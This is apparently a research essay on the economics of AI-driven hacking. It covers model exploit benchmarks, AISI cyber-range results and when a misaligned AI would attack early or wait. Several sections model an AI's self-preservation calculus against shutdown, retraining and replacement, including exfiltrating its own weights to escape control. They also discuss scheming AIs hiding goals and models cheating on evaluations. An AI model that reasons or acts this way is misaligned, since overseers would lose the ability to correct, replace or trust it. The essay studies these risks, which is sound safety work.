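Cheap search is worth much less without an automatic check, which is a cheap test of whether a suspected flaw is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $20,000 in computing and finds 300 suspected flaws, of which 30 are real. If a program can test each one for a few cents, the total stays close to $20,000. If an expert has to spend $500 worth of time on each, checking adds $150,000, most of it spent on false alarms.

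Such a check exists for memory errors. Standard tools report when a running program touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's testers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. The Windows study also suggests that testing matters more than reading code. Across its 84 searches, the number of bugs found had almost no correlation with how many functions the model inspected (−0.04) and a modest one with how often it ran a test (+0.29).

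In the curl scan, the model didn't have this help. It reported no memory errors, so it had to rely on its own judgement. It rechecked every candidate against the source code before recording it, but four of the five flaws it called confirmed still did not hold up. Five findings are a tiny sample, and curl is an unusually well-audited program, but one out of five is far below 112 out of 112. An AI attacker could ask more copies for a second opinion, but they may well misread the code the same way the first copy did.

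A new attack class usually has no such check, because someone has to know what a failure looks like before writing a tool to detect it. Spectre leaked secrets through timing while programs produced correct results and nothing crashed. A tool that looks for forbidden memory access would have found nothing, even if a searcher had run it on a million suspected flaws.

One kind of check works for any method of attack. In their Firefox tests, Xiao and colleagues counted an exploit as successful if it could read a random secret from a file that should have been out of reach. Such a check would accept a completely new class of attack because it tests only the result. But it gives no signal until an attack fully succeeds. A searcher can build on a crash, but an attempt that gets nine-tenths of the way to a new class looks the same as one that gets nowhere. With a tiny p and no partial credit, the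 search takes a very large number of attempts. The searcher also needs its own copy of the target to practise on, or it has to run every failed attempt against the real one.

Nearly all the bugs that Anthropic has published belong to known classes. This is only weak evidence that the model couldn't find a new class, because Carlini and colleagues set out mainly to find memory errors. They chose memory errors because critical software is full of code that permits them, the ones that remain are hard to find and so make a good test, they are easy to verify, and the team knows them well.

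Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Stenberg has seen AI tools find many new errors in curl, all of them of known kinds. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it has seen. It also doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaw, because engineers design software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about it. It admits that this might change if AI-written code becomes too complicated for humans to follow.

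Mozilla's argument is reasonable for a browser, but Mozilla claims more than the argument supports. Spectre came from processors, below the level at which browser engineers reason about their modules. Carlini and colleagues instead write that "there are only so many classes of vulnerabilities" and that most humans who find flaws also reuse known classes. On that view, finding flaws mostly doesn't require a new class, whether or not an AI could find one.

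### Logic flaws

Logic flaws fall between memory errors and new classes of vulnerability. In a logic flaw, the program runs as written, but the code doesn't match the program's purpose. The missing permission check in SAP's software was one. Defenders have known about such flaws for decades, but traditional automated tools struggle to find them because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. For the same reason, the testers lost their near-perfect way of confirming what the model reported.

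Mythos Preview apparently gets around this by working out what the code is supposed to do. It can infer that a login function is meant to keep strangers out, so a way past it is a flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that it found ways to gain administrator rights without permission and to log in without a password or second code, as well as weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. Anthropic reported in May, after a fix was available, that the model's exploit for wolfSSL, one of those libraries, could forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

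The evidence on web application flaws is thinner than the evidence on memory errors. In April, maintainers had not fixed any of the flaws the team had reported, so the team withheld the details. For some other unpublished findings, it released cryptographic fingerprints, which will later prove that the team had certain documents at the time but not that the documents were correct. All the prices the team gives are for work on memory errors.

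Still, a search for new attack classes would most need the ability to judge code by its purpose, and the logic flaws suggest that current models have this ability to some extent. Finding a new class is much harder than finding those flaws. The purpose of a login page is obvious, and its documentation usually spells it out. Spectre broke an assumption that engineers took for granted, so a model comparing code with its stated purpose would have had no statement of that assumption to check.

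### Tedious defences and hard barriers

After finding a flaw in a modern system, an attacker must still get past several layers of defence to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. The first kind forces the attacker through many dull steps that a skilled human could complete but would rather avoid. Copies of a model work through such steps quickly and cheaply, so the researchers expect these defences to become much weaker.

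Cheaper exploits are a problem for a strategy the industry has relied on. Mozilla explains that browser makers aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one. They never expected to eliminate exploits. The strategy worked while writing exploits took expensive human labour, but Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

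Hard barriers held up better. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them that way, even after several thousand scans. Anthropic doesn't say what those scans cost, but at the OpenBSD search's average of $20 per run, the total would be perhaps $60,000 to $100,000. The model also failed to build a working exploit from a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart.

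Mythos Preview has got past some barriers that the testers call hard. One of their examples is a technique that randomises the kernel's location in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. Mythos Preview got past it on Linux by using a second flaw to reveal the location. In nearly a dozen cases it linked two, three or four flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to combine parts into a complete attack concerned them most in internal testing.

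How much a barrier adds to the cost of an attack depends on whether the attacker can check each step separately. Suppose an attack needs two flaws, and each run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding each one. If the attacker can confirm each flaw separately, it can search for one and then the other, and about 6,000 runs and $120,000 give a 90% chance of finding both. If the attacker can only test the whole attack, a single run has to find both flaws. The chance of that is one in a million, so a 95% chance of success costs about $60 million. Barriers are strongest when they hide the attacker's progress. A remote attacker usually gets much less feedback than someone who already has an account on the machine, which may partly explain why the remote attacks on Linux failed and the local ones succeeded.

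### Known flaws get cheaper too

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws (N-days) in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The testers describe two exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

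The model may have had some help from its training, since in a few cases it referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw. The two exploits that the testers describe also need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off.

Xiao and colleagues ran a more careful test in June 2026. They chose recent patches and gave the models only the kind of material an attacker could get from a public fix. The first set was 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. With three attempts at each, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then produced eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

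The second set was 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours for about $2,200. It built complete exploits for eight of them, each turning a restricted account into full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and none of the other models produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

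Automatic checks made these results possible and make them fairly trustworthy. The Windows grader rebuilt each submission, ran it on a fresh machine and checked whether the user's privileges had changed. The researchers still added an AI grader to catch cheating, such as tampering with the test.

Neither test was a full attack. The Firefox exploits worked against one component without the sandbox that surrounds it in the real browser, and the Windows exploits require existing access to the machine. The researchers also ran the tests without the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models. A real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but writing the exploit used to be the step that needed the rarest skills. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. On one of Microsoft's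 faster update schedules, a fix takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled machines, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

The search for new flaws in OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000 and turned up a way to crash machines, along with several dozen other findings. The Windows test, which relied on old flaws, cost $15,700 and produced eight ways to take over a computer that lacked two months of updates. An AI attacker that already had a foothold on such a computer would have no reason to pay for the OpenBSD search.

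## What patience is worth to an attacker

An attacker that could wait for a bigger return might still pay for an expensive search. Patience can mean three separate things, and an AI system could have any of them without the others, even though it doesn't age or get bored. Persistence means carrying on with one task through a long series of steps and failures. Waiting means holding back until an opening appears, such as a new flaw in software the target uses. Investment means paying now for research that may produce a usable method only years later.

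### Work that copies can share

Running many copies at once can replace patience only where the work divides. If a project contains W days of work that copies can share and S days of steps that must follow one another, k copies need

T = S + W/k

days, ignoring the time they spend coordinating. Suppose W is 900 and S is 100. One copy takes 1,000 days and a hundred copies take 109, but no number of copies can finish in under 100.

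Searching a thousand files for flaws is nearly all W. Moving through a network is mostly S, because an attacker can't search the second machine for passwords before getting into the first. Research into a new attack class involves both, since copies can test many ideas at once but each round depends on the results of the last.

Running many copies shortens an attacker's wait only if many different targets would do. If each target offers an opening once every five years on average, an attacker watching 60 of them will see an opening about once a month. This helps a criminal who will rob any company, but not a misaligned AI that needs access to one particular system, such as the one that holds its own weights.

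### Persistence in simulated networks

The most direct public evidence on persistence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

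These results depend heavily on the computing budget, which AISI set at up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. On this evidence, an attacker who split 100 million tokens equally among ten separate copies would finish nothing, while a single copy with the whole budget would have a fair chance.

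AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that on shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains required larger and larger budget increases. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even with a 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

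Persistence can also waste money. In tests by AISI and Irregular, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose because some runs continued long after making a fatal mistake. Past that point, starting a new attempt is better value than continuing. AISI also found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, which is rarely possible when searching for a new class of attack.

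The ranges were easier to attack than real networks. The model started with network access, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder has to stay hidden. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the exact completion rates less certain.

Another common measure is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR uses to track progress in software engineering. It is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It is easy to misread as how long an AI can keep working, but a model with a 14-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 14 hours in much less time. The figure also doesn't show whether the model would wait a day, let alone a year, for an opening.

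The horizon also changes with the token budget. AISI put the best models' 80%-reliability horizon on hacking tasks at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is shaky because in May the longest task in the set took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. But AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest very large token budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

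### The chance of surviving until the payoff

Waiting and investment pay only if the project lasts long enough. If something has a chance q of ending the project each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it survives t years is

(1 − q)^t

| Yearly risk | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 95% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
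| 5% | 99% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

At a 50% yearly risk, a reward three years away has to be eight times as large as one available today, but at 5% it has to be only about 17% larger.

Four things could cut an AI's project short:

- **Replacement:** the developer moves to a newer model. Mythos Preview had a successor within six months.
- **Retraining:** further training changes the goals that made the project worth pursuing.
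- **Shutdown:** someone switches the system off, whether or not they have noticed the attack.
- **A fix:** the software's maker repairs the flaw that the plan relied on.

Fixing a flaw stops the attack that relies on it, but an AI attacker can keep a second flaw in reserve. Replacing the AI may not be final either, since its developer could keep the old weights and run them again.

The yearly risk can determine whether a new attack class is worth developing. In the earlier invented example, after AI cut search costs to a tenth, the new class was worth about 58 and the familiar flaw about 20. That comparison ignored time. Suppose the new class takes three years to develop, the attacker pays for it at the start, and the familiar flaw is ready now. At a 5% yearly risk, the new class is worth about 47, but at 50% its value drops to −10. The two options are about equal when the risk is 20%.

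An AI that expects a short life can make up for it by working faster. If enough copies could finish the same research in three months at the same total cost, the new class would be worth about 45 even at a 50% yearly risk. An AI that expects to be replaced soon therefore has more to gain from dividing its work among copies than one that expects to last.

### Whether a misaligned AI would act early

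Several writers have asked how long a misaligned AI would wait, mostly before trying to seize power rather than before a single hack. The essay *Can the AI afford to wait* argues that waiting may be dangerous for such an AI. Training could replace its goal, which would be a catastrophe by the standards of its current goal. Its developers might also abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as the board firing the chief executive. The AI would have to weigh this "goal decay" against how much waiting would improve its chances, and might attack while still quite weak.

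Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/(1 − q), where q is the yearly risk. At a 50% risk, the chance has to more than double, while at 5% it has to grow by only about a twentieth.

The argument depends on training changing the AI's goal. If an AI already behaves well for hidden reasons, training puts no particular pressure on its goal to change, but doesn't protect the goal either. *Can the AI afford to wait* leans towards the view that the goal would change by accident, but allows that the AI might learn to prevent this or might not mind a small change. One reader doubted that an AI would have a fixed goal to defend. Another thought that some systems would try to break out early whether or not it made sense, because nothing in their training had made them rational about their own future.

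Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also expects an early misaligned AI to have a short life, because more capable models, which may not share its goals, will soon make it obsolete. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals behind good behaviour, and the essay calls one "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The essay doesn't conclude that such an AI would attack. In its fictional example, the AI finds several security flaws in its own data centre but leaves them alone, because none leads to anything worth the risk of getting caught.

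An invented example can't show what a real system would do, but the reasoning is sound. A short life makes waiting less valuable without making a hopeless attack any better. The AI might do better by accepting payment for its help, as Redwood Research proposes. It could also help its successors, for instance by writing insecure software for them to exploit. That would be worthwhile only if a later model shared its goals or chose to reward it, and according to the essay, neither is likely enough to count on.

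By contrast, Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a highly advanced AI would be functionally immortal and could spend decades gaining trust. By the time it acted, people would depend on it for energy, finance and much else, and could hardly resist. Waiting that long requires an extremely low yearly risk of being stopped, since even 5% a year leaves only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Dependence might reduce that risk by making people reluctant to switch the system off. A model that its developer can replace within a year can't count on having decades to wait, but Yampolskiy has a far more powerful system in mind than Redwood does, so both could be right about different AIs.

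The AI's goals also have to extend far enough into the future. In an example from *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI that has to get coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than that. Similarly, an AI that cares only about passing today's test would not value a three-year project, even if nothing could interrupt it.

An attacker's plan can combine acting early with waiting. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of surviving each year, and copying its weights to a computer outside the developer's control would raise this to 95%. The attempt has a 60% chance of success, and the AI does not survive if it fails. Making the attempt first raises the chance of surviving three years from 12.5% to about 51%. An AI with long-term goals might therefore start with a modest attack that lets it wait afterwards. It would need a method quickly, so it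 would tend to use known flaws for that first step.

### How long access and secrets last

The most patient human attackers work for states. In February 2024, CISA and other US agencies said Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. It relied heavily on legitimate accounts and on tools already present on the machines, so its access didn't depend on one flaw staying secret. A government can also keep such a project going after the people who started it leave, which an AI can't count on if its successor has different goals.

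Secret flaws used to last a long time too. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. No feature the researchers tested reliably predicted which flaws would last. They advised planners to use any specific zero-day mostly for short-term operations, and thought a few spares might be enough.

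One explanation they offered for the low overlap was that private exploit developers and public bug hunters looked for different flaws with different techniques. AI weakens that separation because both sides can run the same model on the same code, and copies of a model tend to find the same flaws.

Software maintainers have noticed the change. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026) said that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in about two years. Most of the new reports were correct, and the list was receiving duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that duplicates arrived within the few days it took to get a kernel fix merged. In the same email discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing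 program, had received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws to software projects, replied that it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It said it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is weaker evidence than the experience of maintainers, who see everyone's reports. By May, the Linux kernel's new rules required people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable"*.

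None of this updates RAND's 5.7% figure, because RAND tracked flaws that their finders kept secret, while maintainers see only the flaws that someone reports. A flaw that only one run in a thousand can find may still stay secret for years. But an AI that finds a flaw easily should expect others to find it soon, and would usually do better to break in at once and keep the access than to save the flaw for later. A new attack class would probably stay useful longer, because defenders wouldn't know what to search for. But developing one might take years, and the attacker would have to survive that long to benefit.

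## What changes when the attacker needs no profit and has no career

Human attackers already differ from one another in two of the ways that would set a misaligned AI apart from all of them. Skilled work costs some of them far more than others, and some have to make money from an attack while others don't. Sorting them by these two differences gives four types:

| | The attack must pay | The attack need not pay |
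|---|---|---|
| Skilled work is expensive | Human criminal | State intelligence service |
| Skilled work is cheap | Criminal with AI | Misaligned AI |

The criminal with AI shows how cheap work changes an attacker's choices when attacks still have to make a profit. With the state service, attacks don't have to earn anything, but experts are still scarce, so it shows the effect of removing the need for profit. Both comparisons are imperfect. States have bigger budgets than most criminals, and Charrier and colleagues describe a Russian group that has hacked for both money and espionage.

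The two effects may also reinforce each other. A state may want to enter a system but lack the experts to search it for flaws, while a criminal who can search it cheaply with AI may see no way to make money from it. A misaligned AI could have both a reason to enter the system and the ability to search it for flaws.

### Cheap work that still has to pay

Carlini and colleagues' 2025 paper on monetizing exploits uses a toy model to explain why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. In the model, an attacker's return is the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the development cost. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less. Suppose, with invented figures, that each affected user brings in 50 cents, and that the exploit costs $20,000 for the small program and $1 million for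 the big one. The attacker loses $15,000 on the small program and earns $4 million on the big one. If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the attacker earns $3,000 on the small program and $4.9 million on the big one. The big program is still a much better target, but the small one is now profitable too, and there are many small programs.

To see whether AI could find flaws in such software, the researchers picked 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, read the code and reported 54 flaws. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of high severity and 16 of medium. All 19 were cross-site scripting, an old kind of flaw that lets a stranger's code run inside a web page the user trusts. One involved a new route, through an AI service that describes images, but the underlying mistake was familiar.

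The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per serious flaw. Carlini and colleagues still thought that was too expensive for criminals, since companies with millions of users pay only about $500 on average for a report of this kind of flaw. Human labour probably added more to the cost. The researchers had to check 18 reports for every serious flaw, which at an invented $50 per check adds $900 per flaw. To break even, a criminal would then need to make about a dollar from each of 1,000 users, or nine cents if the model could do its own checking.

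The paper also looks at what criminals do after they break in. Ransomware criminals demand roughly the same amount from everybody because reading each victim's files would take too much work. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the reading, using the public archive of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. They gave it each employee's messages and asked it to describe the people that employee was writing to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could have used for blackmail.

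Processing the whole archive this way would cost several thousand dollars, and one affair in 150 mailboxes is a poor return on that. No other model the researchers tried could reliably spot the affair. They expected prices to fall, though, and pointed out that the newer GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords in the emails than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

The paper therefore predicts that cheap AI work will lead criminals to target neglected software and personalize their extortion. Neither change requires a new class of attack. An AI with no interest in money could use the same reading ability to pressure a system administrator for access instead of cash.

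### What newer models have changed

Part of this is already out of date. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, language models were not good at finding new flaws in popular software, and the model in the extension test couldn't build exploits to check its own reports. Mythos Preview has since done both. Self-checking removes most of the labour cost of attacking obscure software, which makes it more attractive to criminals. But criminals also have less reason to attack obscure software if a model can break into popular software, which is more profitable.

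The outcome may depend on what defenders do. Mozilla has already used an early version of the same model to remove flaws from Firefox, whereas only one of the extension developers answered the researchers and fixed the flaw. If the makers of popular programs keep searching before attackers do, the easy flaws that remain will mostly be in software that nobody maintains.

So far, the figures on real attacks are better evidence about known flaws than about neglected software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the period up to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attribute most of the growth to known flaws and suggest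 that attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into exploits.

The majority is fairly thin. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, while the total rose by about seven flaws a month, so zero-days account for roughly 40% of the increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days in August alone. Without August, the monthly average would be between nine and ten, not much more than in 2025. One month isn't enough to establish a trend, but a few more like August would overturn Google's explanation.

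Attackers also benefit when defenders use AI. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did within a week. The flaw was new, but it was a command injection, a very familiar type in which a program runs untrusted input as a command.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an attack are a greater danger than AI-written exploits. The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) reports that in one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in roughly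 34 hours.

Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, presents this case as a sign that criminals will find more victims worthwhile. That may be right, but the case is weak evidence for it. Breaking into one company to reach 200 others is the same business model as the MOVEit attack, and that model was profitable before AI. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable, and none of the hacking operations used a Mythos-class model.

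### Who uses zero-days

If not needing a profit encourages attackers to look for new flaws, states should use more of these flaws than criminals do. Google's latest full-year count, for 2025, fits that expectation. Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days to particular attackers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 |
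|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Groups seeking money | 9 | 21% |

Spyware vendors, which sell hacking tools largely to governments, don't fit neatly into either column of the four-way comparison, because the seller needs a profit and the buyer usually doesn't. If their customers count as attackers who want information, such attackers used 33 of the 42. Google did not attribute the other 48. Spies are probably overrepresented among those 48, because they try to stay hidden while extortionists have to make themselves known to their victims.

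Criminals still use zero-days regularly. Charrier and colleagues attribute ten to criminals in 2023, five in 2024 and nine in 2025. FIN11 or groups linked to it used at least one zero-day in each of four of the last five years. The need for profit makes attackers more selective about using zero-days, but it doesn't stop them.

State espionage groups don't need to sell anything, but they have still mostly looked for easy flaws in poorly monitored places. Just over half of the zero-days that Google tied to these groups were in security products and edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers that sit between a company's network and the internet. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that would catch an intruder on an ordinary computer. Many of the flaws were also basic, such as a failure to check what a user had typed or was allowed to do.

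### Whether states use new attack classes

Nothing in Google's count for 2025 clearly belongs to a new attack class. The closest candidate is an Android flaw that let attackers escape from Chrome's sandbox. Charrier and colleagues say its class and the route to it "may be new publicly", but they had already seen attackers take the same route with known flaws. The flaw was a use-after-free, a common memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

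Attackers tend to be most inventive when they need one particular target and its defences are good. Charrier and colleagues report that spyware vendors have found novel ways past the newest security boundaries on phones. The iPhone attack that Stone singled out as novel in 2021 came from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. These firms' customers want to get into one person's phone, so an easier phone belonging to somebody else is no use to them. A misaligned AI that needed one particular well-defended system would be in the same position.

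Older cases show that states can go further. Flame, a spying program that researchers uncovered in 2012 and *The Washington Post* attributed to the US and Israel, forged a Microsoft signature using an unpublished version of a known attack. Differential cryptanalysis, a general method of breaking ciphers by comparing how pairs of related messages encrypt, is a better example. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974, while working on what became the US encryption standard. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency, as one of them, Don Coppersmith, revealed twenty years later. Academics published the method only around 1990.

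A government helped keep a new attack class secret for about fifteen years, so the absence of new classes from public counts is weak evidence that states have none. The absence more strongly suggests that states seldom need new classes. Volt Typhoon, for example, relied largely on legitimate accounts.

States also have reasons to hold back a new class of attack they already have. Using it could reveal it to defenders and rivals, and an especially damaging attack could bring retaliation. A misaligned AI would also have reason to keep the method secret. People who discovered the attack might shut the AI down, though it has no territory or trade to protect.

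A state that uses AI is the closest human match for a misaligned AI, because it has cheap labour and doesn't need income. Anthropic's report describes one such group, which it links to Russia. According to the Tribune, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies, and used AI to register web domains, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. It used its cheap labour to do more of what spies already do, but it didn't have the strongest models, and one group is very little evidence.

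### Attacking without having to sell anything

An attacker that doesn't need money can ignore several things that shape a criminal's choice of method, including whether the method can be repeated. A criminal has to recover the fixed cost of an exploit, usually by using it on many victims. An exploit that costs $20,000 and works on only one unusual machine is worthless to most criminals, but it could be worth the money to an AI that wants what is on that machine. More methods are therefore acceptable to the AI, including new flaws and odd combinations of known ones.

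An attacker with a single target, however, has more reason to choose reliable methods, and familiar methods are usually better tested. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of a criminal's exploits fail, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value. With the same failure rate, an attacker with one target has a 10% chance of losing everything, and a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

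An attacker that doesn't need many victims also has less choice among them. If a company has installed its updates, a ransomware gang can move on to one that hasn't. An AI that wants one particular system has to beat that system's defences, although it needs to find only the weakest of them, as Florêncio and Herley observed of targeted attackers. The AI doesn't need a new flaw if the weakest defence is an administrator who reuses passwords, but it needs at least a zero-day if the system's owners have dealt with every known weakness.

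An attacker that doesn't need profit also has less reason to save valuable exploits, such as zero-days or new classes of exploit. Suppose a spyware vendor expects an exploit to bring in another $1 million, and each use carries a 10% chance of exposing it. Each use then costs the vendor an expected $100,000 in future sales. An attacker that needs the exploit only once has no future sales to protect and can use it immediately. An AI with a series of targets would still want to keep some exploits in reserve.

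Criminals who rely on extortion already use their zero-days quickly. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist of Google explains that they have to alert their victims to get paid, so they can't use a secret flaw for long. He was discussing an apparently AI-built exploit that Google caught before its planned mass use. The exploit relied on a logic flaw that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' code probably interfered with its use.

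In the 2025 attack on Oracle's customers, indifference to profit would have lowered the attacker's risk of discovery without any change in the method of attack. Charrier and colleagues date the first known use of the flaw to 9 August at the latest, with suspicious activity from 10 July. The attacker sent extortion emails to executives in late September. An attacker that wanted only to read data or keep its access would not have sent them, and might have stayed hidden for longer.

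An AI that doesn't care about profit may still need money to buy the computing power it runs on. While it is earning that money, it will make much the same choices as a criminal with AI, favouring ransomware and stolen passwords over years of research.

### Fear of arrest and the wish for credit

Fear of punishment deters people unevenly. In September 2026, The Record reported a two-year sentence for an operator of the Ryuk ransomware who had extorted $1.2 million. Other criminals live where foreign police can't reach them. The US charged two alleged leaders of the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, yet Charrier and colleagues found that a group overlapping with it used a zero-day in July 2025.

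Removing that fear mostly favours methods that are likely to get noticed, rather than new ones. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from detection was 8 for the familiar flaw and 2 for the new class. An attacker with nothing to lose faces neither loss, so the familiar flaw's value rises by 8 and the new class's by only 2. But if discovery means permanent shutdown, an AI might have more to lose than a criminal facing two years in prison, and a stealthy new method would become more attractive.

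Career ambition drives much of the search for new attacks. Large software projects pay bounties of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for serious flaws, and finding one earns a researcher recognition. Carlini and colleagues think this is partly why honest researchers neglect small programs, which offer little recognition and usually no bounty.

People with such careers found the best-known attack classes of recent decades:

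- **Return-oriented programming** builds an attack out of pieces of the victim program's own code. Hovav Shacham, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described it in 2007, generalising a trick that hackers had published in the 1990s.
- **Adversarial examples** are inputs with tiny changes that make an AI system misread them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, several of them at Google, described them for image-recognition networks in 2013 while studying how neural networks work.
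- **Rowhammer** changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading the cells next to it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel published it in 2014 as a problem of reliability as well as security. Google's Project Zero turned it into a way of taking over a computer the next year.
- **Spectre** came independently from Jann Horn at Project Zero and from Paul Kocher, an independent researcher who worked on it with several academics.

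None of these discoverers needed a victim, and all of them published under their own names. Curiosity may have motivated them, but they also worked in a profession that rewards surprising results even if nobody can make money from them. The list is biased because spies and criminals don't publish. A similar list made in 1985 would have left out differential cryptanalysis.

A misaligned AI would have no reputation to build, so it would normally look for a new class of flaw only if that helped it get something else. But a model rewarded in training for finding unusual flaws might keep looking for them even when they weren't useful, though there is no good evidence either way.

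The AI could also draw on decades of other people's discoveries. Return-oriented programming became a standard part of real exploits, but criminals are not known to have made much use of Spectre or Rowhammer. Both are hard to get working and depend on the exact hardware, and Spectre often leaks data slowly, which makes it a poor way to steal from thousands of people. Those drawbacks matter less to an attacker that can put a lot of labour into an attack and wants one secret from one machine. Such an attacker could surprise defenders with research that criminals never found profitable, long before it had to invent a new class of attack.

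## The costs that remain: computing power, physical action and footprint

An AI can put a great deal of labour into one attack only while it has computers to run on. If it runs on its developer's machines, someone else pays for the chips and may be able to see what the AI does with them. To run anywhere else, it first has to move its weights, which are a very large file, and it needs chips, electricity and usually money.

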